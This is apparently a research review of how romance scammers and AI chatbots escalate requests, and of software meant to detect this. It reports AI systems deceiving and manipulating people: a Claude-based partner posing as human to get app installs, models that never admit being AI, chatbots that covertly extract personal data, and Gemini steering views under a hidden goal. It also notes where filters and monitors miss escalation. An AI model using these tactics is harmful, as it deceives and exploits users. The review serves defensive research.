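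The evidence behind the stage models is thin. Whitty's 2013 model rests on interviews with 20 people, and Bilz and colleagues found that researchers struggle to obtain complete chat logs, from the first message to the transfer of money. A second review, *What do we know about online romance fraud studies* by Lazarus, Whittaker and colleagues, found that Whitty's model was the dominant framework in the field and that it had limitations. Most of the studies in that review focused on victims, and only eight on offenders. People may also remember a fraud as a neater progression than it was, because they now know which early favours led to the losses.

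### Inside the scam compounds

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied romance-baiting from the offenders' side. In this scam, the offender builds a friendship or romance with someone and then steers them towards a fake cryptocurrency platform. It is better known as pig butchering, a name the team avoids because it dehumanises the victims.

Between 2022 and 2025, the team interviewed 145 insiders from scam operations in Southeast Asia, along with five victims. Of the insiders, 115 had done low-level work, most of them as victims of human trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The team divides the scam into three phases, which they call Hook, Line and Sinker.

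In the Hook phase, workers contact large numbers of people, often pretending to have texted the wrong number. One trafficked worker had to find out each target's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience within the first few conversations. The worker's team then decided whether to continue. Workers dropped people who had little money, rarely replied or kept expressing doubts. These small requests therefore help workers select targets as well as prepare them, a possibility suggested by the refusals in Freedman and Fraser's inventory study.

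Scammers ask promising targets to move to an encrypted app, supposedly for privacy. Another trafficked worker said that they also persuaded targets to delete their dating apps because the relationship was serious. Neither request costs the target any money. Moving to another app takes the conversation away from the platform's fraud checks, and deleting the dating apps makes it harder for the target to notice when the scammer's profile changes.

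The Line phase is weeks or months of daily conversation. A scammers' playbook that the team obtained recommends turning care into gentle commands, such as telling the target to put down the phone and eat properly, or to go to bed. The purpose is to build a habit of obedience. The commands recur but don't escalate, and a caring partner might give the same ones, so they would be very hard to recognise as preparation for fraud.

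In the last phase, the Sinker, victims invest money on the fake platform and see small gains, which they can often withdraw as real money. The scammers then press them to make larger and more urgent investments. When victims try to withdraw the larger sums, the scammers invent fees, freeze the account or blame system errors, and they continue until the victim runs out of money or gives up. In a message that Gressel and colleagues reproduce, one victim says they have deposited 80,000 USDT, a cryptocurrency tied to the US dollar, but cannot afford the last 40,000.

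The requests do not always rise steadily, and one scammer retreated to a smaller request before asking for more. The victim told the team about refusing several times to invest because it seemed risky. The scammer praised this caution and apologised, then suggested that the victim help to manage the scammer's own account instead. The scammer said that the victim could decide how much to invest and that it would be fine to earn just a little. Talk of a future together followed, and the victim gradually gave in.

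The person making the requests can change too. Of the 145 insiders interviewed, 127 described systematic hand-offs from junior to senior staff. In a division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on the first two phases, and the rest handled the Sinker phase, management, money laundering and technical work. The victim sees a single partner throughout, so a monitor that followed the whole conversation could still connect the requests.

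An AI company might not be able to see a scammer's requests escalate. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work to polish messages, translate them or draft replies. Nobody described a scam that AI ran from beginning to end, partly because trafficked labour was still cheaper. The researchers expect AI to take over more of the early conversation while skilled people continue to handle the money. If that happens, the company providing the AI model would see friendly messages and no request for payment.

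These interviews are strong evidence of how the organisations train and divide their staff, but weaker evidence of how often a scam follows the plan, because the team did not count growing requests in actual conversations. The team also worked from field notes rather than recordings to protect the insiders, and all five victims came from one peer-support group.

### A week with an AI partner

Gressel and colleagues then tested whether an AI system could carry out the Line phase. They recruited volunteers for a study of how people form relationships online, and 22 completed it. For seven days, each participant exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for at least 15 minutes a day per partner. Participants thought both partners were people, but one was an AI agent built mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent added small typing errors, delayed its replies and restarted conversations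 that had gone quiet. The human partners worked at the lead author's university and had six hours of training in the scammers' methods.

On the seventh day, each partner tried to persuade the participant to install a harmless app that stood in for a fake investment platform. The AI partner succeeded with 46% of participants and the human partners with 18%. Participants also reported more trust in the AI partner (p = 0.007) and sent it most of their messages. One participant called the AI's companionship "almost addictive".

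The AI partner's instructions included no smaller favour before the request to download and review an app. The first three days covered introductions, food, hobbies, childhood, work and a gentle question about mental well-being. On the fourth day, the AI partner pretended to be ill to gain sympathy. On the fifth, it mentioned helping a friend to improve a productivity app, and on the seventh it made the request. The conversations became more personal over the week, so the AI partner may have asked the participant to disclose more as time went on.

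The experiment therefore shows what an AI partner can obtain after a week of building rapport, but it doesn't measure what escalation adds. For that, the team would have needed another group in which the partner first asked for something small, such as an opinion on the app's name. To measure the effect of the rapport, they would also have needed a group that received the main request on the first day.

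The gap between 46% and 18% is less certain than it looks. With 22 participants, it means that about ten people installed the AI partner's app and four installed the human partner's. The team calls the difference significant but reports no test of it. Each participant received both requests, so a test would depend on the people who installed only one of the apps. If all four who installed the human partner's app also installed the AI partner's, six people installed only the AI partner's app, and a split that uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If even one person installed only the human partner's app, the probability rises to about 7%, above the usual 5% threshold for significance.

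The two requests also differed, since the human partners recommended a puzzle app and the AI partner asked for help with a productivity app it claimed to have worked on. Some participants may have found the productivity app more useful or felt they were doing a friend a favour. Both partners had introduced themselves as part of the study team, which probably made any app seem safer than one from a stranger. An app also costs far less than an investment. Gressel and colleagues warn against reading the 46% as a prediction of how many people would lose money.

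The researchers also tested safeguards by asking GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 in several ways whether they were AI. The models had been instructed to keep up a human persona, and none said it was AI in any trial. A user who asks a suspicious partner this question therefore learns little from a denial.

In another test, the team ran three content filters on 250 romance-baiting dialogues. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 2.0% of them, OpenAI's moderation tool 18.8% and Google's Perspective 1.6%. The team inspected the flags, judged them all mistaken and therefore reports a detection rate of zero. OpenAI's tool, for instance, had classified a playful remark about the target's awkwardness as harassment. Llama Guard flagged 97.6% of tax scam dialogues because these contained open threats and demands.

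OpenAI's tool flagged the scam dialogues 47 times as often as ordinary chats, of which it flagged only 0.4%, but it flagged the scams for the wrong reason. The difference may simply reflect the length of the scam dialogues. Each ran for seven days with 30 to 50 turns a day, and one misread message was enough to flag the whole dialogue. The results also provide little evidence about escalation. The filters judged each message separately, and the dialogues, which GPT-4.1 had written, covered only the Hook and Line phases and so contained no demand for money.

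### When money first comes up

In *Victim as a Service*, Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues (2025) collected a large set of conversations with real scammers, recorded from the first message, which earlier researchers had lacked. Their system, Chatterbox, uses a language model to play the victim. It ran accounts for 37 invented people on the social networks Truth Social and Bluesky, waited for strangers to write, and replied under human supervision. Over seven weeks in the summer of 2025, it held conversations with 568 scammer accounts.

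One conversation from a pilot version lasted 28 days. A self-described Ukrainian beautician wrote to "Jason", a 53-year-old software engineer, and asked about his age, job and routine. On the fifth day, in the twelfth message, she asked to move to WhatsApp or Telegram. She then asked for photographs, used a magazine article to bring up Bitcoin, and offered advice if he told her about his account on a cryptocurrency exchange. On the twelfth day, she pressed him to install a trading app from outside the official store. The requests escalated, although none was for money.

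In the conversations, 63.4% of scammers asked to move to another app. They typically named one after 11 messages and gave a phone number after 24. In 20.1% of conversations, the scammer asked for a selfie, usually after the move to WhatsApp. Payment details came much later, and most conversations ended without any. The table covers the main types of detail that could reveal how a scammer planned to get paid.

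| Detail in the conversation | Share of conversations | Median number of messages before it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Web link | 9.4% | 24 |
| Email address | 4.4% | 60.5 |
| CashApp account | 3.7% | 70 |
| Image, such as a screenshot of a trading app | 4.1% | 70 |
| Cryptocurrency address | 2.9% | 74 |

Web links come up earlier partly because the count includes links to social media accounts. Only 16.9% of conversations contained any detail of this kind, and the average conversation ended after 44 messages, so the medians describe only the minority of scams that got far enough to produce one. They also show when a payment detail appeared, which is not necessarily when the scammer first asked for money. Chatterbox had instructions to draw out payment details by playing an eager beginner, which may have made some of them appear earlier.

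Some scammers never ask for money. Spokoyny and colleagues describe a common approach in which the scammer talks about successful investments until the victim asks to join in. The largest explicit request in the conversation then comes from the victim. A detector that looked only at the scammer's requests would miss the point at which the victim asks to invest.

The team also had a language model label the methods that scammers used to build trust. It found appeals to liking, such as friendliness, in 95.7% of conversations, but appeals to commitment and consistency in only 11.5%. The second category is closest to the foot-in-the-door technique because it covers attempts to make people act in line with what they have already said or done. The low figure suggests that scammers rely much more on being liked than on extracting small promises, at least early on. The figure might be higher if more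 conversations had reached the point of payment.

### Demands after the first payment

The best evidence about the later part of a scam comes from people who paid. In *An Explorative Study of Pig Butchering Scams*, Acharya and Holz (2024) analysed 2,570 accounts by victims from two public databases of cryptocurrency fraud. In 1,175 of these, the victim explained how the scammers had taken the money. Acharya and Holz classed 275 of the 1,175 (23%) as cases in which the scammers demanded a fee or tax before victims could withdraw their funds, and kept adding new fees.

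Repeated fees are the clearest sign of continuing demands in these accounts, although later fees are not necessarily larger. The 23% is also not an estimate of how often scammers escalate, because each account seems to have received only one label (the five groups add up to exactly 1,175). Victims in the fake investment platform group may well have faced growing demands too.

Withdrawal fees work differently from the favours in the laboratory experiments. Someone who has signed a petition loses nothing by refusing to donate, but a victim who refuses the next fee has to accept that the money already on the platform is gone. Paying $2,000 to recover $50,000 can seem reasonable to a victim who still believes that the balance is real. The deception about the balance may therefore explain the payment better than any change in how victims see themselves.

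Of the 1,280 accounts that described emotional manipulation, another 210 (16%) concerned scammers who discouraged the victim from discussing the relationship or its rewards with other people. This is well below the 50% in the invented example of a second warning sign, pleas for secrecy. The true share could be higher because no account was counted in more than one group.

Acharya and Holz also studied social media videos, posts and messages by 146 victims. In the YouTube cases, scammers typically groomed their targets for three to eight weeks before a cryptocurrency fraud, and for two to four months when they combined romance with investment. The researchers chose cases partly because they involved long grooming, which they used to distinguish pig butchering from other fraud, so the figures cannot show what share of all scams begin with long grooming.

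### Scams that take only one call

Telephone scammers can make a series of requests within minutes. In *An analysis of scam baiting calls*, Wood, Kepkowski and colleagues (2023) studied 341 recordings made by scam baiters, who pretend to be victims and publish the calls on YouTube. The recordings total about 90 hours, an average of about 16 minutes each.

In the most common type of scam call, the caller claims to represent the US Social Security Administration. The caller asks the victim to confirm their identity and write down a case number, then says that the victim's social security number is linked to serious crimes and that paying a fee will settle the matter quickly. In refund scams, the victim gives information about their phone or computer, then installs software that lets the caller control it. Sometimes a "supervisor" takes over once the victim has installed the software or confirmed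 their bank details.

Wood and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the order of topics in the scammers' speech and found consistent sequences for each type of scam, which suggests that the callers follow scripts. They interpret the early tasks as commitments, since a victim who writes down a case number has begun to treat the case as real. This is plausible, but the same callers also threaten arrest, claim official authority and insist on an immediate decision, so researchers cannot use the recordings to separate the effect of the small tasks from the effect of fear.

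Scam baiters' recordings don't show how real victims respond. The baiters try to prolong the calls, and many recordings end before the later stages of the script. The scammers' opening lines are probably the most reliable part, since the scammers have no reason yet to treat the caller differently from anyone else.

A genuine technical support call could follow much the same order. The adviser greets the customer, checks their identity, asks what is wrong, requests remote access and perhaps charges for the repair. Each request depends on the one before it, so the task determines the order. The scam is fraudulent because the problem does not exist, and a list of the requests would not show that.

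Some scams are even shorter. Spokoyny and colleagues left out lottery and tax-debt frauds because the demand is obvious almost immediately. Bilz and colleagues cite research on online fraud in general, which found that asking many people for modest sums was one successful method. A scammer who takes £20 from each of 10,000 people doesn't need to escalate requests to any of them.

### How late the alarm would sound

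If a program raises an alarm only when a second request for money is larger than the first, the alarm in a romance-baiting scam would usually come after weeks of conversation and at least one demand for payment. By then the victim would trust the scammer, and may have made a withdrawal that seemed to prove the investment was genuine.

Such an alarm could still prevent most of the loss, because the first investments are often small and the ruinous ones come later. But it can be difficult to persuade the victim to act on it. Bilz and colleagues describe research by Sorell and Whitty on victims who disregarded warnings from other people because they believed they were in love. A warning from a program might work no better, especially if the scammer has told the victim that outsiders would not understand the relationship.

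Warning people at the first request for money would be earlier and simpler than waiting for evidence of escalation, because it only requires recognising that someone is asking for money. In a small trial with 12 users of dating platforms, described in the same review, Dickerson and colleagues displayed warnings at risky moments such as a first request for money. The warnings raised awareness and reduced risky behaviour. Everyone who received them looked at the linked safety advice, while nobody in the control group looked at the advice available to them. This approach would also fail if the conversation had already moved to an encrypted app, where the dating platform could no longer see it.

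A program that also counted requests for privacy, photographs and a change of app as warning signs could raise an alarm much sooner, perhaps within the first dozen messages. But it might raise too many false alarms to be tolerable, because people who like each other make these requests all the time.

### The missing honest conversations

We cannot calculate a false positive rate from any of these collections, because the researchers deliberately filled them with scams. Spokoyny and colleagues had people check the first ten exchanges with each stranger and end any conversation that did not clearly look like a scam. Acharya and Holz discarded accounts that did not fit their definition, and Wood and colleagues removed recordings without realistic scam calls. These decisions made sense for studying scammers, but they removed the conversations that would show how often honest people escalate.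 Gressel and colleagues included 250 ordinary chats, but a language model wrote them, and the team used them only to test the filters.

A request to change apps appeared in 63.4% of the Chatterbox conversations, but its value as a warning sign depends on how often honest strangers make the same request, and that figure is missing. If 30% of honest strangers who start chatting on a social network also suggest another app, the request is only about twice as common among scammers and is weak evidence of a scam. If 3% of them do, it is about 21 times as common among scammers. Even then, if one in every 1,000 strangers is a scammer, only about 2% of the people who suggest another app would be scammers.

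Scammers are probably more common than that among strangers who write first to a middle-aged user with few followers, so the sign would be more useful there. A social network or dating site could count how often its ordinary users make the same requests, and in what order. Bilz and colleagues recommend that researchers work with such companies, but note that access to private conversations would need strict rules to protect innocent people.

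## Experiments in which an AI system makes the requests

Records of scams cannot show what effect a small first request has, because scammers do not choose at random which victims receive one. In an experiment, researchers can control what an AI system asks for and in what order. In the week-long romance-baiting test, an AI partner took the scammer's place, but it was not instructed to ask for a smaller favour before the main request. An earlier and much milder experiment with a bank's chatbot did begin with a small request.

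### A chatbot that asks for feedback

Adam, Wessel and Benlian (2020), in *AI-based chatbots in customer service and their effects on user compliance*, built a customer-service chatbot for online banking. They recruited German participants through Facebook groups and told them to ask the chatbot whether they could use their debit card in the United States. After answering, the chatbot asked them to fill in a feedback questionnaire that took five to seven minutes. In two of the four versions, it first asked for a rating of one to five stars.

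The researchers also made two versions more human-like. In these, the chatbot introduced itself as Alex, referred to itself as "I", made small talk and responded sympathetically to what people told it. The table shows how many people agreed to the questionnaire.

| Version | Questionnaire only | Star rating first |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 63% | 77% |
| Human-like chatbot | 84% | 95% |

Asking for the rating first multiplied the odds of agreement by about 2.5, close to the 2.2 found in experiments in which people made the requests. The human-like features multiplied the odds by about four. Adam and colleagues had expected the small request to work better on people who felt more human contact in the chat, but they found no sign of this.

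The result for the small request is fragile because the analysis left out 22 people who refused to give a rating. Freedman and Fraser kept such people in their analysis. Suppose about half of the 179 people who remained before this exclusion were asked for a rating. If the 22 would also have refused the questionnaire, including them lowers agreement in that half from about 86% to about 65%, compared with about 74% among people who heard only the main request. About a third of the 22 would have had to agree for the two halves to have equal agreement rates. The researchers also removed 97 people who failed a check on whether they had noticed features of the chat, such as the second request, and this could have distorted the comparison too.

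The chat ended as soon as people answered, so the experiment measured agreement, not completed questionnaires. The researchers, not the AI system, wrote the dialogue and chose the order of the requests. The AI software, IBM's Watson Assistant, interpreted what people typed.

The chatbot's requests were ordinary commercial ones. A bank that wants feedback has little reason to hide the questionnaire, and many customers would probably still give a star rating if they knew the questionnaire came next. Adam and colleagues recommend that companies test techniques that appeal to customers' wish to be consistent. If companies follow that advice, honest chatbots will escalate their requests more often, and escalation will become a weaker sign of manipulation.

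Later researchers have mostly studied other settings or other techniques. Boos, Schauer and colleagues (2024), in *(Un-)persuasive robots*, ran three experiments on human-like features and the foot-in-the-door effect in robots. Büttner, Gutzmann and colleagues had a robot use the door-in-the-face technique. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2020) had a chatbot ask 790 people for a charitable donation, varying the chatbot's identity and the questions it asked. Siddique and Kwon (2025) propose how the two techniques might work for AI sales agents but leave testing to future research.

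A chatbot can also raise compliance by making a single request seem smaller. *Legitimization of paltry favors effect and chatbot-moderated fundraising* (2024) found, in a survey experiment with 609 people, that a message presenting even tiny donations as worthwhile made people more willing to donate. Guilt and concern about self-image explained part of the increase. A detector that looks for growing requests would miss this tactic because it involves only one request.

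### Chatbots built to collect personal information

A chatbot that asks for personal details can start with someone's hobbies and work up to their income. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 502 people to one of 12 chatbots. Each chatbot combined one of three language models with one of four sets of standing instructions, which participants could not see. Participants could talk about whatever they liked and learned the study's full purpose only afterwards.

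One set of instructions made the chatbot behave normally. The "direct" set told it to ask openly for personal information in every exchange. The "user-benefits" set told it to answer the person's question first and then ask. The "reciprocal" set added sympathy, short stories about other people's experiences and assurances of confidentiality.

More than 90% of the people who talked to one of the three malicious kinds of chatbot disclosed personal information, and more than 80% responded to every request for it. When a form instead offered people a more personalised chat in return for personal details, 24% disclosed something and 6% answered every item.

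The direct and user-benefits chatbots collected the most personal information, in similar amounts. The reciprocal chatbots collected less, but significantly more than the normal ones, which obtained almost nothing from most people. People disclosed their age, hobbies and country most often, and sensitive details such as health conditions and income less often.

Participants also rated the chatbots on five-point scales. They trusted the direct chatbots significantly less than the normal and reciprocal ones, and the user-benefits chatbots less than the normal ones. Trust in the reciprocal and normal chatbots did not differ significantly. Participants saw the direct and user-benefits chatbots as riskier for their privacy than the other two.

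Lower trust made the information less reliable. The researchers confirmed that 40 people had given false details, which either contradicted their records on the recruitment site or were obviously invented. Of these people, 33 had talked to a direct or user-benefits chatbot, four to a reciprocal one and three to a normal one. Zhan and colleagues therefore consider reciprocity the most effective strategy for an attacker, even though it produced fewer details.

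As the team describes them, none of the strategies moved from trivial questions to sensitive ones. Requests did escalate within some chats, but clumsily. Several direct chatbots asked where the person lived and then which city or area, and one participant complained of feeling interrogated. A user-benefits chatbot that had already collected names, addresses and childhood memories in a chat about siblings abruptly asked for contact information, which the participant found odd and distracting. In these cases the larger request seems to have made people more suspicious, probably because it had little to do with what they wanted to discuss.

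The chatbots that ran on Mistral 7B, a small model, did almost the opposite of escalating. They typically asked for personal details in the first two or three exchanges, then gradually shifted to answering questions. A detector designed to find escalating requests would probably have missed these chatbots, although they had the same malicious instructions as the others.

A detector that counted requests for personal details would have done much better, because in about 85% of conversations the normal chatbots rarely asked for any. But those chatbots had no task that required them, whereas a clinic's booking assistant would need a patient's name, date of birth and symptoms.

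Researchers could test whether the order of such questions matters by asking two groups the same ten questions, ordered from least to most sensitive for one group and shuffled for the other. Newer models would probably follow either plan more reliably than the three in the trial. The largest of those, with 70 billion parameters, already obtained significantly more information than the two small ones, and people saw it as no riskier.

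### Google DeepMind's studies of manipulation

In the experiments so far, researchers told the AI system how to influence people. Akbulut and colleagues also tested what a model did when it had a hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate. They ran nine studies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, on public policy, investment and health supplements.

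Participants first rated their view of a policy, or their preference between two funds or two supplements. About a third then read cards with one-sided arguments. The others chatted with Gemini for at least five exchanges while it tried to move them towards one side. In one version, the researchers told Gemini to use specific manipulative cues. In the other, they gave it only the hidden goal and told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.

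Afterwards, participants gave their view again and received two requests with apparent real-world consequences. In the policy studies, they were asked to sign a petition and donate part of a bonus of about £3 to a campaign group. In the investment studies, they could ask to talk to a financial adviser and stake a small bonus on their chosen plan. In the health studies, they could ask to consult a health adviser and spend some of their bonus on a trial supply of the supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious.

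The percentages below come from the team's counts for the three countries combined. "Changed sides" covers only people who began on the side that the cards or the model argued against.

| Subject | Outcome | Cards | Gemini with hidden goal only | Gemini told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy | Signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy | Donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
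| Investment | Changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Investment | Asked for adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Investment | Staked bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health | Changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health | Asked for adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health | Paid for trial supply | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Gemini was much better than the cards at changing people's minds about investments, and moderately better on policy. On health, it did better than the cards only when it had instructions to manipulate. Its effect on what people did was smaller. The groups differed significantly on only two of the six requests, the petition and the investment of the bonus. The comparison with cards also mixes the effect of manipulation with the effect of having a conversation, since people may have understood the funds better after asking questions about them.

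Results differed by country on every measure, most consistently between India and the other two countries. An estimate of how well a technique works on British users could therefore be badly wrong for Indian users.

The team then counted manipulative cues in Gemini's responses in the policy studies. Cues appeared in 30.3% of responses when Gemini was instructed to use them, and in 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal and no such instructions. But the extra cues added little influence. None of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two versions. For the petition, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2 percentage points fewer signatures with the extra cues to about 5 points more.

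On the other two subjects, instructing the AI system to manipulate people sometimes made it more persuasive. People who already leaned towards the favoured investment came to hold that view more strongly, and more people changed their minds about supplements. The team did not count cues in those studies, so it is unclear whether the cues caused these effects.

Participants changed their beliefs or took the action Gemini encouraged less often in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt. They changed their beliefs more often where it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on the sources of information around them. These are correlations, and the team did not correct for the number of comparisons. Gemini may have appealed to fear and guilt when a participant was already resisting, in which case the appeals did not cause the failure.

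The series of requests in the policy studies resembles the foot-in-the-door technique. Participants could first sign the petition, and those willing to sign could then write a short statement of support. Donating was the more costly commitment. But the experimenters made these requests in every condition, including the one with cards, and no group received the donation request alone. The studies therefore cannot show whether the petition made people more willing to donate, or whether Gemini would have chosen to ask for a signature first.

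### Scoring one response at a time

Akbulut and colleagues used another language model to check each response for eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, disparaging other groups, casting doubt on people's surroundings, casting doubt on their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. Any of these can appear in a single message, whereas escalation takes several. The companion chatbot that asks for a name, then a birthday, then £40, then £200 could score zero on all eight cues if it asked politely each time.

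The cues come from the taxonomy by El-Sayed and colleagues, which lists 37 features of AI systems that can contribute to persuasion. It sorts them into six groups: trust and rapport, human-likeness, personalisation, deception, manipulative strategies, and changes to how choices appear. The list does not include sequential requests or the foot-in-the-door technique. The closest entry is probably anchoring, in which an initial figure or suggestion influences later judgments. Anchoring might help explain why a huge first request makes the next one look reasonable.

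El-Sayed and colleagues did not intend the list to be complete. They kept mechanisms that the literature clearly links to persuasion, and foot-in-the-door seems to meet that standard after decades of experiments. They may have left it out because most of the listed features, such as flattery, threats or a human name, describe what a system writes or how it presents itself at a given moment.

Unlike the records of scams, DeepMind's work provides a comparison, for single cues, with a model that is trying to help. In simulated policy conversations, with a language model playing the participant, the team told one version of Gemini simply to help the participant reach a decision. Cues appeared in 1.9% of its responses. They appeared in 22.3% of responses, about 12 times as often, when the model had a hidden goal, and in 64.5% when it had instructions to manipulate.

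This likelihood ratio shrinks if a monitor flags any conversation that contains at least one cue. If cues occurred independently in each response, the monitor would flag about 9% of helpful conversations with five responses and about 72% of those with a hidden goal, a ratio of about 8. With 20 responses, it would flag about 32% and 99%, a ratio of about 3. Real cues probably cluster, which would change these figures. A rule that works for single messages can still raise many false alarms in long conversations, where slow escalation is most likely.

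The helpful version is also an easy comparison, because it was not trying to persuade anyone. An honest fundraiser is trying to persuade people, and may describe a famine in frightening terms because famine is frightening. To estimate how many honest persuaders a monitor would flag, researchers would need to test it on a model that states its goal openly and argues for it fairly.

Judging even a single message is difficult. The language model that scored the cues matched experts' labels about 95% of the time on clear examples. On a harder set of mostly borderline cases, it matched people's labels only 57% of the time. Experts agreed weakly with the model and even less with ordinary raters.

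### Scoring a whole conversation

Some evaluations score a whole conversation by its result. El-Sayed and colleagues describe Make Me Say, a text game from OpenAI in which one AI system tries to get another, playing a human, to say a particular word without becoming suspicious. A model could win either by leading up to the word in small steps or by asking one clever question, so a count of wins does not measure escalation.

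Akbulut and colleagues also list several benchmarks that use more than one exchange. DeceptionBench examines models' reasoning for signs of deception, OpenDeception simulates conversations between AI agents to assess the risk of deception, and PersuSafety tests whether models refuse unethical persuasion tasks. A model can escalate its requests without lying and without being given an obviously unethical task, so it could do well on these tests and still escalate. Akbulut and colleagues add that simulated users may not respond as people do.

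DeepMind's design would need only a few changes to measure escalation. Researchers could give the model the goal of obtaining the donation and let it decide what to ask for along the way. Counting how often its requests grew would show whether it escalates without instructions to do so. A second group of participants could talk to a model that announced the donation request at the start, which would show how often a model escalates when its goal is open. For a third group, the model would have the same hidden goal but could make only one request. If it raised less money than in the first group, the first group's smaller requests probably helped.

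The conversations would also have to be longer. DeepMind required only five exchanges, while the scammers described earlier often spent weeks on friendly conversation before bringing up money. Keeping volunteers talking for weeks is expensive, and deceiving them for that long is harder to justify. Companies that run companion chatbots already have months of real conversations and could search those for escalating requests.

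## Tests of software that looks for escalation in conversations

A company needs software that recognises escalating requests before it can search its stored chats for them or warn a user during a conversation. Researchers have mostly tested software on related tasks, such as recognising a scam or a grooming attempt, naming the stage a scam has reached, or predicting when the next stage will begin. Only some of these tests included honest conversations, which are needed to count false alarms.

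### Three ways to process a conversation

The simplest software scores each message on its own. The content filters that failed to recognise any romance-baiting dialogue worked this way. This method can catch a threat or a suspicious link, but not requests that escalate over several messages.

Other software classifies the transcript as a whole. It can compare the last request with the first, but if it runs only after the conversation ends, the user may already have paid.

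A third method updates a risk score as messages arrive and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The alarm can come in time to help, but each update is another chance for a false alarm.

A running score also depends on which messages the software keeps. *Enhancing Privacy in the Early Detection of Sexual Predators* (Chehbouni, De Cock and colleagues, 2025) uses a window that slides through the chat one message at a time. A classifier labels each window, and the system raises a warning if enough of the last ten windows look like grooming. Old messages drop out of the window, so it may no longer include the companion chatbot's £40 request when the £200 request arrives.

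Adnan, Manjunath and Khare (2026), in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory*, had a language model summarize a conversation and assign a threat level after the first three messages. The model then updated both every five messages if it detected no threat, and every two if the threat was high. A summary can preserve an early request for weeks if the model included it.

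### Predicting the last stage of a scam

*PreScam* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested running scores on a large collection of real scams. It began with 177,989 reports that the public sent to the Better Business Bureau's Scam Tracker website between February 2024 and November 2025. Many were useless for studying conversations, such as one that read, in full, "I was not paid for the work that I done."

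GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, picked out 25,402 reports that seemed to describe several exchanges between scammer and victim. The team dropped those with fewer than two rounds of engagement, leaving 13,007, and then removed faulty entries, leaving 11,573. Nearly a third were employment scams.

A second language model then divided each report into three stages. Initial contact covers how the scammer reached the victim. Engagement is a series of rounds, in each of which the scammer uses at least one of nine psychological techniques, such as authority, urgency or an appeal to consistency. Termination is the outcome. Three reviewers checked a sample of 200 and gave the final versions an average score of 7.4 out of 8.

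The main task was to predict, after each turn, whether the scammer's next move would enter the termination stage. The AUC here is the chance that software scores a turn just before that stage higher than an earlier turn. The table shows seven of the twelve methods.

| Method | Trained on these reports? | AUC | Average warning, in turns before the final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn number only | Yes | 77.6% | 1.76 |
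| Word frequencies | Yes | 81.1% | 1.58 |
| BERT | Yes | 83.4% | 1.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | No | 69.9% | 1.74 |
| Qwen3-235B | No | 68.7% | 1.33 |
| GPT-4o mini | No | 67.4% | 1.80 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | No | 63.3% | 2.03 |

The best method was BERT, a small language model from 2018 that the team trained on 80% of the reports and tested on the rest. It beat guessing by 33.4 points. A program given only the turn number beat guessing by 27.6 points, so a turn's position alone could account for about five-sixths of BERT's advantage.

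Counting turns works well here because the stories are short and similar in length. They average 3.87 rounds of engagement, and most have between three and five. If every scam had exactly four rounds, counting turns would score 100%. The method would do much worse on real chats that last from ten minutes to two months.

The words help somewhat with detection. BERT scored 65.6% on average precision, which gives more weight to finding the rare final turns without false alarms, and the counter scored 53.3%.

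The four general language models did worse than the counter, but the comparison slightly favors the counter because it had learned from training data how long these reports usually run. The language models received only instructions and the story so far. In a second task, general models had to list the scammer's remaining actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted 79% of them with no limit on the length of its list, and 64% when told how many there were. General models may therefore predict a scammer's actions quite well and still misjudge when the scam will end.

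The warning times also need careful interpretation. Sun and colleagues set each method's threshold so that it flagged 10% of the turns that should not have triggered an alarm. Most methods then gave a warning about one and a half to two turns before the final stage, and the counter did so slightly earlier than BERT. A turn or so may be enough time to stop a payment if the user reads the warning and believes it.

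However, every conversation in the collection is a scam, so the false positives are all earlier turns of scams. A warning three turns before the demand for money counts as an error, even though it would be useful to the victim. The 10% false positive rate therefore doesn't measure how often the software would interrupt an honest conversation.

The task also differs from detecting escalation. The termination stage may be when the scammer demands money, when the victim sees through the scam, or when the scammer disappears. The model that structured the reports had instructions to merge any exchange without a psychological technique into a neighbouring one, which removes much of the uneventful talk in which slow escalation takes place. The tested software also read short summaries of victims' recollections, which may be neater than the events were.

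All the general models in the test are older than the best models of late 2026, which may do considerably better. Most of the later studies described below also used older models, so they don't establish whether the newest ones do better.

*ConVAWG* (2026) is a set of artificial conversations between abusers and their victims. It includes a test in which software reads the history of a relationship and predicts the next conversation's level of escalation, from 0 to 4. A rule that repeats the current level is accurate most of the time, because levels often stay the same. But the rule never predicts a jump, so it can't give early warning of one.

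### Naming the stage a scam has reached

*Real-time Chatbot Romance Scam Detection in Stage Classification* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot for the messaging app Line that tries to distinguish a first request for money from later ones, which is part of detecting escalation. Users paste in a message or describe what happened, and GPT-4o assigns it to one of seven stages taken from a later version of Whitty's model. The chatbot can then explain the classification and suggest precautions.

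The researchers tested the software on 152 texts from Reddit, which they had labelled by hand. It put 100 of them (66%) in the right stage, but the results varied widely.

| Stage | Texts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for an ideal partner | 12 | 75% |
| Meeting the ideal profile | 13 | 69% |
| Grooming | 58 | 74% |
| First request for money ("the sting") | 28 | 29% |
| Further requests for money | 14 | 93% |
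| Sexual abuse | 4 | 100% |
| A second scam on the same victim | 23 | 61% |

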